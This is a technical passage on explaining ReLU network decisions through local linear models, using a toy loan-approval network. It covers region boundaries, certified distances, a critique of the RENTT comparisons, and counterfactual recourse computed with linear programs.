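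The usual reply is that the rule includes the region's conditions as well as the weights. One of those conditions is x2 ≤ 2, so the full rule says that x2 makes no difference as long as it is at most 2. In OpenBox, Chu and colleagues report both the weights of the formula and the coefficients of every non-redundant inequality, which they call polytope boundary features, to explain why the input falls under this formula and not another.

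The reply is stronger than it may look, because a complete list of inequalities cannot hide a relevant feature. Suppose that a feature appears in none of them. It can then take any value, with the other features fixed, and no hidden unit will switch. But a first-layer unit with any weight on that feature would switch at some sufficiently high or low value. All first-layer weights on the feature must therefore be zero, and in an ordinary layered network it has no influence on anyone's score. (If the list omits inequalities that valid inputs can never violate, the conclusion is weaker. A feature with zero weight that is missing from such a list cannot change this applicant's score by itself, within its valid range.)

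By the same argument, nearly every feature of a trained network will appear in the inequalities that define the region. These often mix dozens of features, and few people can read such a list. The inequalities also don't give the formula that applies beyond each boundary. For example, x2's weight of 3 beyond x2 = 2 comes from the neighbouring region's formula. An explanation with a zero weight should at least name the inequalities that contain the feature, and give the neighbouring formulas if there are few enough. The distance to the nearest boundary, the subject of the next section, indicates how far the input can move before the zero weight may change.

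The region matters most when every weight is zero. Sudjianto and colleagues call an activation pattern trivial if all the units in at least one layer are off, because the score is then constant. In the loan network, this happens in the four of its seven regions where u is off. From the weights alone, an applicant at (−1, 1) would conclude that no feature matters. With the region, the explanation becomes "refuse everyone with x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 2", so the applicant can at least see what would have to change first.

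### The OpenBox experiments of 2018

Chu and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, in the image experiments that compared the exactness of OpenBox and LIME. The tasks were to distinguish ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. The researchers tested only a sample of the images because LIME could not process the full test sets within 24 hours. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour and computed the cosine similarity between the two images' weights, which is 1 when the weights are proportional.

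The similarity for OpenBox was exactly 1 on about half of the images, because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. LIME, which fits a new model to new samples for every image, had lower similarities throughout. But exact weights can change abruptly even between almost identical inputs. The loan applicants at (1, 1.99) and (1, 2.01) have weights (1, 0) and (1, 3), with a cosine similarity of only 0.32, and an explanation that left out this jump would be more consistent but less accurate.

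Chu and colleagues also displayed the weights as images and judged their readability by eye. For boots and bags, the weights highlighted recognisable parts, such as the ankle and heel of the boot, but for coats and pullovers they were cluttered. The network classified 86.8% of the coat and pullover test images correctly, against 83.9% for logistic regression, a single linear classifier, and Chu and colleagues regard the clutter as a trade-off for that accuracy. Training the network with sparse, non-negative weights made the collar and breast of the coat stand out and left accuracy at 86.7%. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they cover very small networks and the LIME software of the time, but they established that exact weights can be hard to read and that training can make them easier to read.

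### RENTT and the claim to ground truth

In a broader comparison, Monke and colleagues used RENTT to compute effects and contributions from the network's local linear models. They call the results ground truth for judging other methods. They compared the contributions with those from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, a relative of SHAP that fixes the features at the input's values one after another.

Monke and colleagues used two simple functions and seven public data sets, whose inputs were all scaled to the range 0 to 1. The networks had hidden layers of eight and four units, except the one for the Forest Cover Type data (581,012 records with 54 features), which had 64 and 32. Memory limits prevented the other methods from producing local explanations for that data set. The table gives the results for the rest. Each difference is the root mean square over the features, averaged over the inputs,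 and the last column is the relative error they report for SHAP against RENTT.

| Data | Records, features | LIME–SHAP difference | SHAP–RENTT difference | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = \|x\| | generated, 1 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 199% |
| Linear function | generated, 3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 383% |
| Diabetes progression | 442, 10 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 478% |
| California house prices | 20,640, 8 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 549% |
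| Iris species | 150, 4 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 2,548% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768, 8 | 0.06 | 1.27 | 2,391% |
| Wine quality | 178, 13 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 3,926% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728, 6 | 0.10 | 5.93 | 10,379% |

Monke and colleagues conclude that the established methods fail to capture the true importance of features, but their own simplest cases undermine this. For y = |x|, SHAP's values differ from RENTT's only by a constant 0.5, because SHAP measures from the average output and RENTT from zero. That constant accounts for almost all of the reported 199% error. For the linear function y = 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, Monke and colleagues also attribute most of the gap to the intercept. They kept the intercepts in the comparison on purpose, as part of how each method works, but the result is a 383% error between two correct explanations of this function.

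The very large percentages for classification are also partly due to the divisor. Monke and colleagues define the relative error as the difference divided by the average size of both methods' values, but dividing the published differences by the published percentages gives a different divisor. For the car data, it is 0.072 whether LIME is compared with SHAP or with RENTT, although RENTT's values are far larger than SHAP's. The divisor therefore appears to be the size of the first method's values alone, here LIME's. RENTT's average contributions elsewhere in the paper suggest that the stated definition would give roughly 350% for the car data instead of 10,379%.

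The classification results probably also mix units. RENTT takes its weights from before the final softmax, so its contributions add up to scores, which have no upper limit. The much smaller values from the other methods look like shares of a probability. For the loan applicant, this would be like comparing a score of −2 with a probability of 0.12.

The comparison of global importance, meaning importance across a whole data set, has similar problems. For the linear function, Shapley Effects gave x1 a value of 0.057 and x2 0.0034. Monke and colleagues object that x1's share is too large, since its weight is only four times that of x2. But Shapley Effects divide up the variance of the output, which grows with the square of the weight. If the features have the same spread, x1 should therefore get 16 times as much as x2, which is close to the published ratio of about 17.

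In another test, they applied each method to a network and to the equivalent decision tree built from it. The results should be the same, since these methods use only a model's outputs, but for three of the four smaller classification data sets they differed by 150% or more. This is probably because the two models were not equivalent at some of the points the methods queried. RENTT builds the tree only from activation patterns that occur in the data, and Monke and colleagues note that an input with a new pattern has no path through the tree. LIME, SHAP and BreakDown all query artificial mixtures of feature values, which can easily have new patterns.

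Some of the disagreement between the explanation methods is real. On y = |x|, LIME's values formed plateaus or smooth curves, depending on its settings, even after correcting for the intercept. On the house prices, SHAP and BreakDown gave noticeably different explanations, differing by 0.28 although they share a baseline.

RENTT supplies ground truth for the local weights, because they are the network's own, but not for "importance", which has no single definition. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison may favour one interpretation. A fairer test would use scores for every method and compare effects with effects. For SHAP, one could choose a baseline in the same region as the input and check that mixtures of the two also stay in that region. Each Shapley value should then equal the effect times the difference from the baseline, and any deviation would be a sampling or programming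 error.

RENTT's speed advantage is easier to accept, because contributions take one multiplication per feature once the weights are known, whereas the other methods have to query the model many times. Mean runtimes for local explanations were 0.02 to 0.04 seconds for RENTT, 13 to 28 for LIME, 26 to 76 for BreakDown and 74 to 198 for SHAP. RENTT first has to build its tree, which had 7.6 million nodes for Forest Cover Type, but explaining a single decision does not require a tree.

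### Searching for influential training labels

A local linear model shows how the network's weights produce a decision, but the network learned those weights from data that may contain biased labels. An applicant might ask whether the decision would have changed if a few past cases had been labelled differently. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, search for such cases. They call a training set with a few changed labels a counterfactual dataset if a network trained on it reverses the decision.

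There are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000, so trying every combination is impossible. Kim and colleagues rank the labels by two scores. The first comes from ridge regression, a stabilised form of ordinary linear regression. Ridge regression's prediction for the applicant is a weighted sum of the training labels, z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + …, where the z values depend only on the features. A label with a large z, positive or negative, has a large influence on the prediction.

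The second score is the share of hidden units that are in the same state for the training example and the applicant, with more weight on layers near the output. The method averages the two scores, flips the labels of the highest-ranked training examples, retrains the network and checks the decision. It stops when the decision changes or it reaches a limit on flips, here about 0.1% of the labels.

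The local linear model motivates this procedure, but the ranking does not use its weights. Kim and colleagues expect inputs with similar activation patterns to have similar local weights. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but switching a single unit can change the weights a lot, as the loan applicants at (1, 1.99) and (1, 2.01) show.

On three small data sets, Kim and colleagues tried every permitted flip of a single training label to find the correct answers. At least one flip reversed the decision for 65 people, and their method found one for 61 of them. Choosing labels at random worked for 31 people, and choosing the training examples closest to the person worked for 28. On four larger data sets, with 200 people each, the method reversed between 9% and 22% of decisions, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the two simpler strategies. Most of the computing time went into retraining, about three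 minutes per person on the largest data set.

A successful search is convincing evidence that the decision depended on a few labels, because flipping them and retraining the network changes the decision. Anyone repeating the check should keep the random seed fixed, since retraining alone can sometimes change a borderline decision. Establishing that the flipped labels were biased also requires knowing how people assigned them. On the larger data sets, a failed search is weak evidence that the decision did not depend on a few labels, because the method tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

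## Measuring the distance to the next region boundary

The boundary distance is the distance from the input to the nearest region boundary. The local formula is sure to hold within that distance in every direction. This single number is useful because a region often has too many defining conditions to read.

### The formula

Inside a region, the input z of each hidden unit is a linear function of the network's input, and the unit switches where z = 0. A step that reaches this surface has to change z by |z|. If the gradient of z is (1, 3), a step of length 1 changes z by at most √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so the shortest step to the surface has length |z|/3.16. The nearest of these surfaces gives the boundary distance:

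boundary distance = smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all hidden units

For the applicant, the inputs to h1, h2 and u are 1, −0.5 and 0.75, and their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The three distances are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and the boundary distance is 0.5.

The denominator depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a step. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove the formula for the whole family of p-norms, of which three are common:

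| Length of a step | Matching size of the gradient | Value for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line (Euclidean) length | Euclidean length | 3.16 |
| Largest change in any one feature | Sum of the absolute weights | 4 |
| Total change over all features | Largest absolute weight | 3 |

The second column gives the dual norm. By Hölder's inequality, a step changes z by at most its length times the dual norm of the gradient, and some step attains this limit. Each of the applicant's gradients has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, so all three norms give a distance of 0.5. For the approved applicant at (1, 3), which unit has the nearest boundary depends on the norm. The surfaces of h1 and h2 are at distance 1 in every norm, but the surface of u, which has an input of 3.75 and gradient (1, 3), is at 1.19 in the Euclidean norm and 0.94 if length means the largest change in any feature.

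Redundant inequalities do not change the computed distance. For the applicant at (1, 1.5), every path to the surface x1 = 0, where h1 switches, leaves the region first, so that surface cannot be nearer than the true boundary. The formula for u treats its switching line as straight, although the line bends at x2 = 2. This does not affect the distance either, because no unit switches before the step reaches the nearest surface, and all the formulas are correct up to that point. The boundary distance can therefore be computed without linear programs.

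Most of the computation goes into finding the gradients of all the hidden units. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) use the frozen-mask method described earlier to compute these gradients in parallel. In their test on handwritten digits, a training step that used all the gradients took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds using a separate backward pass for each unit.

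A program has to skip units whose gradient is zero, such as u in region 000, because they cannot switch anywhere in the region. For max-pooling, z is the difference between the largest value and each other value in the pooling window.

### What the distance certifies

The formula x1 − 3 is exact everywhere within 0.5 of (1, 1.5). No larger radius would do, since h2 switches at (1, 2).

A certificate for the decision needs a second distance, from the input to the line where the local model's own score is 0. This is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights, here 2/1 = 2. (With several classes, it is the smallest such value over all rivals, computed from the differences in scores and weights.) Croce and colleagues prove two statements about the pair:

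- If the boundary distance is the smaller, the decision cannot change within it.
- If the distance to the local decision line is the smaller, it is the exact decision distance.

The first applies to the applicant, whose refusal is certain within a distance of 0.5. The exact decision distance is 1.107 (derived in a later section), so the certificate covers less than half of it. The nearest approval lies across the boundary at x2 = 2, beyond which the formula x1 − 3 no longer holds.

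The second applies to an applicant at (2.8, 1.5). The region boundary is again 0.5 away, but the line x1 = 3, where the local model's decision changes, is only 0.2 away. The network and the local model agree on every input within 0.5, so the network's decision can't change any closer than that line. The decision distance is therefore exactly 0.2, and a step just past (3, 1.5) leads to approval.

When the local decision line is farther away than the region boundary, the distance to the line alone doesn't establish how far the input can move before the predicted class changes, because the nearest point on the line may lie outside the region, where the network computes a different linear function.

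Restricting inputs to their valid ranges can enlarge the certificate. If x2 could never exceed 1.8, h2 could not switch, and the applicant's boundary distance would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Croce and colleagues limit pixels to the range from 0 to 1, which raised their certified distances by 20% on average. The distance to a surface within such limits has no closed formula, but a small optimisation over one variable finds it. The unrestricted distance is never larger than the restricted one, so a program can check units in order of unrestricted distance and stop once the next unrestricted distance is at least as large as the smallest restricted distance found.

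### Comparison with other certificates

*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives the same quantity in the Euclidean norm. Its "simplex certificate" is the smaller of the distances to the region boundary and to the local decision line. The paper presents it only as a lower bound on the decision distance, although it is exact whenever the local decision line is nearer than the region boundary.

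The certificate's main advantage is speed. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, it took 0.004 seconds to compute, while three established methods took between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. Singla and Feizi copied the competing times from the original papers, so differences in computers and software may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a roughly 200-fold difference.

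They did not compare the size of their certificates with those from rivals of the faster method. Croce and colleagues compared theirs with those from a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which replaces the ReLUs with a convex approximation, so its certificates can extend beyond the current region. The table shows average certified distances in the Euclidean norm for one-hidden-layer networks that Croce and colleagues had trained to have large regions.

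| Data | Smaller of the two distances | After checking up to five neighbouring regions | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| German traffic signs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On the digits, the simple certificate covers less than a third of the distance that Wong and Kolter's does, so Croce and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's for their main evaluation.

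Singla and Feizi also propose a "decision boundary certificate" for networks with one hidden layer. It considers the decision lines of all conceivable activation patterns at once. To make this feasible, it allows units to be partly on and replaces the exact size of the weights with an upper limit. In their test, it certified a smaller distance than the simplex certificate for every example.

A different kind of certificate comes from a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere in a chosen set of inputs. Bringing the score to 0 takes a step of at least |score|/L, however many regions the step crosses. In a piecewise-linear network, L is the largest norm of the weights in any local linear model. For the loan network this is 3.16, from the weights (1, 3) in region 111. The applicant at (1, 1.5) is therefore certain to be refused within a distance of 2/3.16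 = 0.63, which is larger than the 0.5 from the boundary distance. For the applicant at (2.8, 1.5), the Lipschitz certificate is only 0.06, although the exact distance is 0.2. Someone who needs to certify only the decision can compute both certificates and use the larger, but the Lipschitz constant does not show how far the local formula holds.

Finding the exact constant is much harder than finding a boundary distance. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends an existing method from ReLU networks to all continuous piecewise-linear ones, including those with max-pooling. The method divides the input space into parts and computes an upper limit on the rate in each. It then keeps splitting the part with the highest limit and discards any part whose limit is below a rate already found elsewhere. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially. If the user stops early, the current upper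 limit is still valid and gives a smaller but correct certificate. A constant for the whole input space can be reused for every applicant, whereas the boundary distance must be recomputed for each.

### Typical sizes

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, in a network with random weights, the average distance from a random input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of hidden units. This is far larger than one might expect from the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with depth.

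Each hidden unit adds, on average, a limited amount of boundary surface, so the total surface grows in proportion to the number of units. The points within ε of a boundary fill a share of the input space that is roughly ε times this total. If ε is a small enough fraction of 1/(number of units), that share is small, and most inputs are more than ε from any boundary.

The proof covers random weights, such as those before training. To see how training changes the distance, Hanin and Rolnick measured it at 10,000 random points in networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. The average rose early in training and then fell, staying between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. For three hidden layers of 64 units each, that is about 0.002 to 0.008. Using training or test images instead of random points gave similar results. Individual distances varied by several orders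 of magnitude, so the average is a poor estimate for any single input.

Lee and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest region boundary for 10,000 test images of digits in an ordinarily trained network. The median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.009. No two test images shared a local formula. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one pixel by a single step moves the image by 0.004, so the certified ball around the median image contains no other image that an ordinary file could store. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, the median distance was 0.00006.

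These figures give the distance only in the direction where the boundary is nearest. The applicant's region extends without limit to the right and downwards, even though the boundary distance is 0.5. Ranges for single features are often more useful to the person concerned. For the applicant, they are x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 ≤ 2. Lee and colleagues computed such ranges for each measurement in the vowel recordings. Each range holds the other features fixed, so changing several features at once can leave the region even if each change is within its range. An applicant at (1, 3) can move to (0.01, 3) or to (1, 2.01) and stay in region 111, but making both changes, to (0.01, 2.01), turns u off.

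Real data also occupy only a small part of the input space. Most arrays of pixels do not look like a face, and the arrays that look like one lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2023) extended Hanin and Rolnick's lower bound to distances along such a surface. The bound is still inversely proportional to the number of hidden units, with a constant that depends on how the surface curves. They measured these distances only on artificial curves. When they placed a circle in spaces of higher and higher dimension, the average distance hardly changed.

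In an experiment on images, paths through realistic portraits crossed fewer regions per unit of length than straight lines between the same portraits, which pass through unrealistic images. This suggests that each linear formula holds over a longer distance along the data than away from it. However, the network was trained on random labels, so the result may not hold for one trained on a real task.

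### Training for larger regions

In 2019, two groups tried to enlarge the regions during training. Croce and colleagues added a penalty for every training example that was too close to a boundary:

max(0, 1 − boundary distance/γ₁) + max(0, 1 − distance to the local decision line/γ₂)

Each term becomes zero once its distance reaches the target, γ₁ or γ₂. The second distance counts as negative if the network misclassifies the example, so mistakes always add a penalty. In practice, the method averages over several of the nearest surfaces, which speeds up training.

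The penalty was meant to improve provable robustness, but it also makes exact distances more common. The last two columns show the share of test images for which the local decision line was near enough to give the exact Euclidean distance to the decision boundary.

| Data and network | Error, ordinary training | Error, with penalty | Exact distance, ordinary training | Exact distance, with penalty |
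|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 12.27% | 11.15% | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 9.61% | 10.22% | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.59% | 1.51% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6.73% | 7.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.86% | 10.30% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

The traffic-sign result is impressive but exceptional. The shortcut almost never works in ordinary networks, and the penalty hardly helped in convolutional ones. Accuracy also fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When Croce and colleagues trained for robustness to small changes in every pixel, the error rose from 24.6% to 34.6%. When they trained for robustness to changes with a small Euclidean norm, it rose from 23.3% to 40.9%.

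Larger regions also made other checks faster. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can verify a decision exactly by using a 0-or-1 variable for each uncertain ReLU. If the boundaries are far away, few ReLUs are uncertain. On an ordinary digit network, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and certified at most 1% of them. With the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

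Croce and colleagues used their exact distances to test a leading attack, a program that searches for small changes that fool the network. For 2,330 of 12,596 traffic-sign images, the change it found was at least 10% larger than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% larger. Robustness estimates based on the best attack found so far may therefore be considerably too high for individual images.

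Lee and colleagues wanted stable explanations rather than robust decisions, so their penalty, ROLL, has no term for the decision boundary. For each hidden unit, it penalizes ‖∇z‖² and any |z| below 1, which lowers the denominator of the distance formula and raises the numerator. In the digit network, the median distance rose from 0.0006 to 0.009 with accuracy still at 98%. At a median distance of 0.03, accuracy was 97% and some similar-looking digits, such as a 1 and a 7, ended up in the same region.

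Even 0.009 is only a little more than two brightness steps in one pixel. The distances required too much computation for an 18-layer network that classified photographs with about 270,000 input values. Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient could change in a small neighbourhood of each image. The method reduced the median change by about 6% with no loss of accuracy, so it worked at this scale, but the gain in stability was modest.

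Researchers have since also pursued provable robustness in other ways. Splittgerber describes growing interest in networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, including ones that replace ReLUs with units that sort their inputs. Such networks are still piecewise linear, but training limits how fast the score can change, wherever the region boundaries are.

### A poor measure of robustness

The earlier loan example showed that an input can cross a region boundary without changing the decision, so a small distance to the boundary is not evidence that the decision is fragile. A large distance supports the claim that the decision is robust, provided the local decision line is also far away.

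The score does not jump at a region boundary, so crossing one changes the class only where the score is already at the decision threshold. An applicant at (0.01, 0) is 0.01 from the nearest region boundary, because h1 switches at x1 = 0. The score is −2.75 on both sides of that boundary, and the nearest approved point is 2.84 away from the applicant.

Trained networks show a similar gap. Croce and colleagues' ordinary digit network, with 1,024 hidden units, had an average decision distance between 0.34 and 0.98. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest an average distance to the nearest region boundary of 0.0015 or less for that many units. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in depth, but the decision distance is probably hundreds of times larger.

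A second objection is that two networks that compute the same function can give different boundary distances for the same input. Suppose a developer adds two copies of the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2.6) to the first hidden layer and connects them to u with weights +1 and −1. The copies cancel for every input, so no applicant's score changes. But for the applicant at (1, 1.5), x1 + x2 − 2.6 equals −0.1 and has gradient (1, 1), so the boundary distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07.

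The certificate is still true, because the formula holds within 0.07, but it is seven times weaker. With 2.5001 in place of 2.6, the distance would be 0.00007. A developer can use this method to make the boundary distance of any chosen input as small as desired without changing any decision. Ranking two models by their boundary distances is therefore unsafe, because the models may compute exactly the same function.

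### Counting only changes of slope

One fix is to count a boundary only if the local model's weights change there. Hanin and Rolnick define region boundaries this way, and Lee and colleagues call the larger regions "complete linear regions". Under this definition, the cancelling units have no effect, and the applicant's distance is 0.5 again. For the applicant at (0.01, 0), the distance rises from 0.01 to 0.24, because the slope first changes at x1 = 0.25.

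Hanin and Rolnick prove that exact cancellation has probability zero when the weights are random. It is much more common for a unit to switch while everything after it is off, as with h1 at (0.01, 0). Hanin and Rolnick nevertheless describe the minimum over all units as an exact formula for the distance to a change of slope. Here the formula gives 0.01, but the true distance is 0.24, so in general it is only a lower bound.

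A boundary matters if crossing it changes the score's weights. When a ReLU switches on, the weights change by g·∇z, where g is the derivative of the score with respect to that unit's output. One backward pass gives g for every unit. For the applicant at (1, 1.5), h2 has g = 3 and gradient (0, 1), so crossing x2 = 2 changes the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The two cancelling units switch together and contribute (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which sum to zero and leave the weights unchanged.

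Dropping every unit with g = 0 and taking the minimum over the rest can certify a distance that is far too large. At (−0.01, 0), in region 000, u is off, so h1 and h2 both have g = 0. The input to u is constant, so u has no surface in this region either. No units remain, and the distance appears to be infinite. But h1 switches on at x1 = 0, which gives u a new formula, and the slope changes at x1 = 0.25, a distance of 0.26.

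A correct method has to cross the nearest boundary, recompute the formulas on the other side and continue outwards in order of distance until the slope changes. GeoCert, described in a later section, searches for the decision boundary this way. The search can pass through many regions, so finding the distance to a change of slope takes more computation than finding the simple minimum.

The repair also fails when units cancel almost perfectly. If the copies have weights of +1 and −0.999, crossing their surface changes each of the applicant's weights by 0.001. The slope does change, so the distance drops to 0.07 again, though no applicant would notice the difference. Reporting the change in the weights along with the distance is more informative. For the original network, the applicant would learn that the formula holds within a distance of 0.5 and that the weight of x2 rises from 0 to 3 beyond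 the nearest boundary.

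## Finding a counterfactual inside the same region

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have to change for the lender to approve. A counterfactual is a changed input, x′, that receives a specified decision, in this case approval. Finding one is easiest inside the applicant's own region, where a single linear formula gives the score.

### The problem and its constraints

The task is to minimise the cost of changing x into x′, subject to these constraints:

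- The target class scores at least m more than every other class, where m is a chosen margin.
- Fixed features, such as place of birth, keep their values.
- One-directional features, such as age, move only in the permitted direction.
- Every feature stays within its valid range.
- Each categorical feature, such as type of housing, takes exactly one of its permitted values.

The lender's network has only one score, so for an approval the first constraint is simply that the score be at least m.

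The usual measures of the change are the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all features, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change. Minimising the L1 norm tends to change few features, while minimising the L2 norm tends to spread the change over many. Either norm can include feature weights to make different units comparable, such as years of employment and euros of income.

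The margin is necessary because the lender approves only scores above 0, and because solvers satisfy constraints only up to a small tolerance. In its experiments on small ReLU networks, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a margin of 0.0001, 10,000 times the solver's tolerance, and runs the original model again on every input the solver returns. Such a small margin protects only against rounding. A change that should still work after the lender retrains the network needs a larger margin, as a later section explains.

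With several classes, the target must outscore every other class, not only the current one, because a third class could outscore both. If any change of decision will do, outscoring the current class is enough. Croce and Hein solve one problem for each other class, requiring only that it score at least as high as the current class, and keep the solution that changes the input least.

### The program for one region

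We add the region's inequalities to the list of constraints so that the counterfactual stays inside the region. Every constraint on a continuous feature is then linear. If we minimize the L2 distance, the objective is quadratic and the problem is a quadratic program. If we minimize the L1 distance, it becomes a linear program once we write each feature's change as a nonnegative increase minus a nonnegative decrease. Standard solvers find the true minimum in both cases.

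A network usually receives a categorical feature as one input per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Linear constraints alone would permit an applicant who is 0.4 tenant and 0.6 owner. Ruling this out requires whole-number variables, which turn the problem into a mixed-integer program. If there are only a few combinations of categories, it is simpler to fix each combination in turn, solve for the continuous features and keep the result closest to the original input.

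For the applicant at (1, 1.5), the constraints are x1 − 3 ≥ 0 for the decision, and x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 ≤ 2 for the region. The nearest point that satisfies them is (3, 1.5), at distance 2. If x1 stands for income, scaled as before, the applicant would have to earn 70,000 instead of 50,000. The score at (3, 1.5) is exactly 0. Requiring a score of at least 0.1 moves the counterfactual to (3.1, 1.5), at distance 2.1.

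### A closed formula and a check

If we ignore the region's inequalities and there is only one rival class, the counterfactual has a closed form. Let the gap g be the amount by which the score has to rise. The table shows the smallest change that closes the gap, with results for a refused applicant at (1, 2.4). This applicant is in region 111, where the weights are (1, 3), and has a score of −0.8, so g is 0.8 without a margin.

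| Cost | Cheapest change | New values | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Each feature moves by g times its weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights | (1.08, 2.64) | 0.25 |
| L1 | Only the feature with the largest absolute weight moves, by g divided by that weight | (1, 2.67) | 0.27 |
| Largest change in any one feature | Every feature with a nonzero weight moves by g divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in the direction that raises the score | (1.2, 2.6) | 0.2 |

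Setting a feature's weight to zero keeps its value fixed. If x2 cannot change, for example, x1 has to rise by the full 0.8. With several classes, the weights are again the target class's weights minus the rival class's.

The next step is to check whether the new point satisfies the region's inequalities. If it does, it is the nearest counterfactual in the region, because leaving out constraints can never increase the minimum distance. Another region may still contain a nearer one. For example, the point (3, 1.5) passes the check, but there is a nearer approval in another region.

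The check fails for an approved applicant at (3.2, 2.05) who wants to know how close the approval was to a refusal. The applicant's score is 0.35, and the L2 formula gives the point (3.165, 1.945), at a distance of 0.11. But this point violates x2 ≥ 2 and lies in region 101, where the formula x1 − 3 gives a score of 0.165, so the applicant would still be approved. Adding x2 ≥ 2 as a constraint gives (3, 2), at a distance of 0.21.

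The same procedure works for larger networks. A program can first solve the problem without the region's inequalities, then add the ones the solution violates and solve again, repeating until the solution violates none. It often needs only a small fraction of the inequalities.

### What it means when there is no solution

If the solver reports that the constraints contradict each other, no permitted change that keeps the activation pattern leads to the target decision with the chosen margin. Solvers can return a checkable proof of this in the form of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction, such as 1 ≥ 3.

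An applicant may be able to get approved in another region even when the program has no solution. Suppose x1 is fixed at 1 and only x2 can change. Inside region 101, x2 has no effect on the score, so the program has no solution. But in region 111, the lender approves the same applicant once x2 exceeds 2.67.

The contradiction may come from the limits on features or from the region itself. Solving again without the limits shows which is responsible. In region 110, where every score is −2.75, there is still no solution, so the contradiction comes from the region itself.

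For ordinary linear classifiers, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that everyone can reach the favourable decision if one feature with a nonzero weight can change without limit. If every changeable feature is limited, a fixed feature can make approval impossible for some people. For example, if three yes/no features add one point each, approval takes three points, and a fixed feature subtracts 1.5 points from some people, those people can reach at most 1.5 points. Inside one region of a network, the guarantee applies only if the region extends without limit in the direction the feature must change, as region 101 does for x1.

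A region's formula can also hold outside the region, as Singla and Feizi note. For example, the two cancelling copies of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2.6) from the previous section add the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 2.6 to the region of the applicant at (1, 1.5). The nearest approval with the same activation pattern is then (3, −0.4), at a distance of 2.76 instead of 2. If x2 cannot be negative, no approval has that pattern, although the formula x1 − 3 still gives the correct score at (3, 1.5). The closed-form answer is therefore worth checking with the network even when it lies outside the region.

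### Describing every counterfactual in the region

Every input that satisfies the constraints is a counterfactual, not only the optimal one, so in region 101 the full set is x1 > 3 and x2 ≤ 2. The set is convex, so any weighted average of two counterfactuals from it is also a counterfactual. An applicant can choose from the set without first specifying how to rank the options.

Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018) argue in *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* that a single changed input that gets approved can be a poor explanation of a refusal, because the inputs around it may still be refused. Their algorithm instead returns a space of changes, each of which reverses the decision. It took 12 minutes on average for what they call small but realistic networks.

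Dethise and Canini (2024), in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, collect such sets over a range of inputs that the user specifies with linear constraints. They write the network as a mixed-integer program, and the solver finds every activation pattern that occurs in the range, from which the linear models and regions follow. To find the inputs that receive a particular decision, they add the inequalities that rank its score above all the others. For the loan network, this would describe all approvals in three pieces, leaving aside the boundary points:

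- x1 > 3 and x2 ≤ 2
- x1 > 0, x2 > 2 and x1 + 3·x2 > 9
- x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 3

Dethise and Canini's main example is Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the bitrate for streaming video. It has 25 inputs, two hidden layers with 768 and 128 units, and six possible bitrates. They fixed 23 inputs at their averages and mapped the decisions over the other two, network throughput and the amount of video in the buffer. The chosen bitrate rose with both, as it should, but it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second without ever taking the available value of 1,200.

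Such a map gives the counterfactuals for every point on it, such as how much more throughput would move the choice from 750 to 1,850. But it covers only one slice of the input space, so Pensieve may well choose 1,200 when the other 23 inputs are different. The method also has to find all the patterns in the range, which is much harder than solving a program for one region. The examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but solving time has no upper limit, and network size predicted it poorly. Dethise and Canini say that the method does not apply to computer vision or language models.

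### Fifty-four linear programs on image networks

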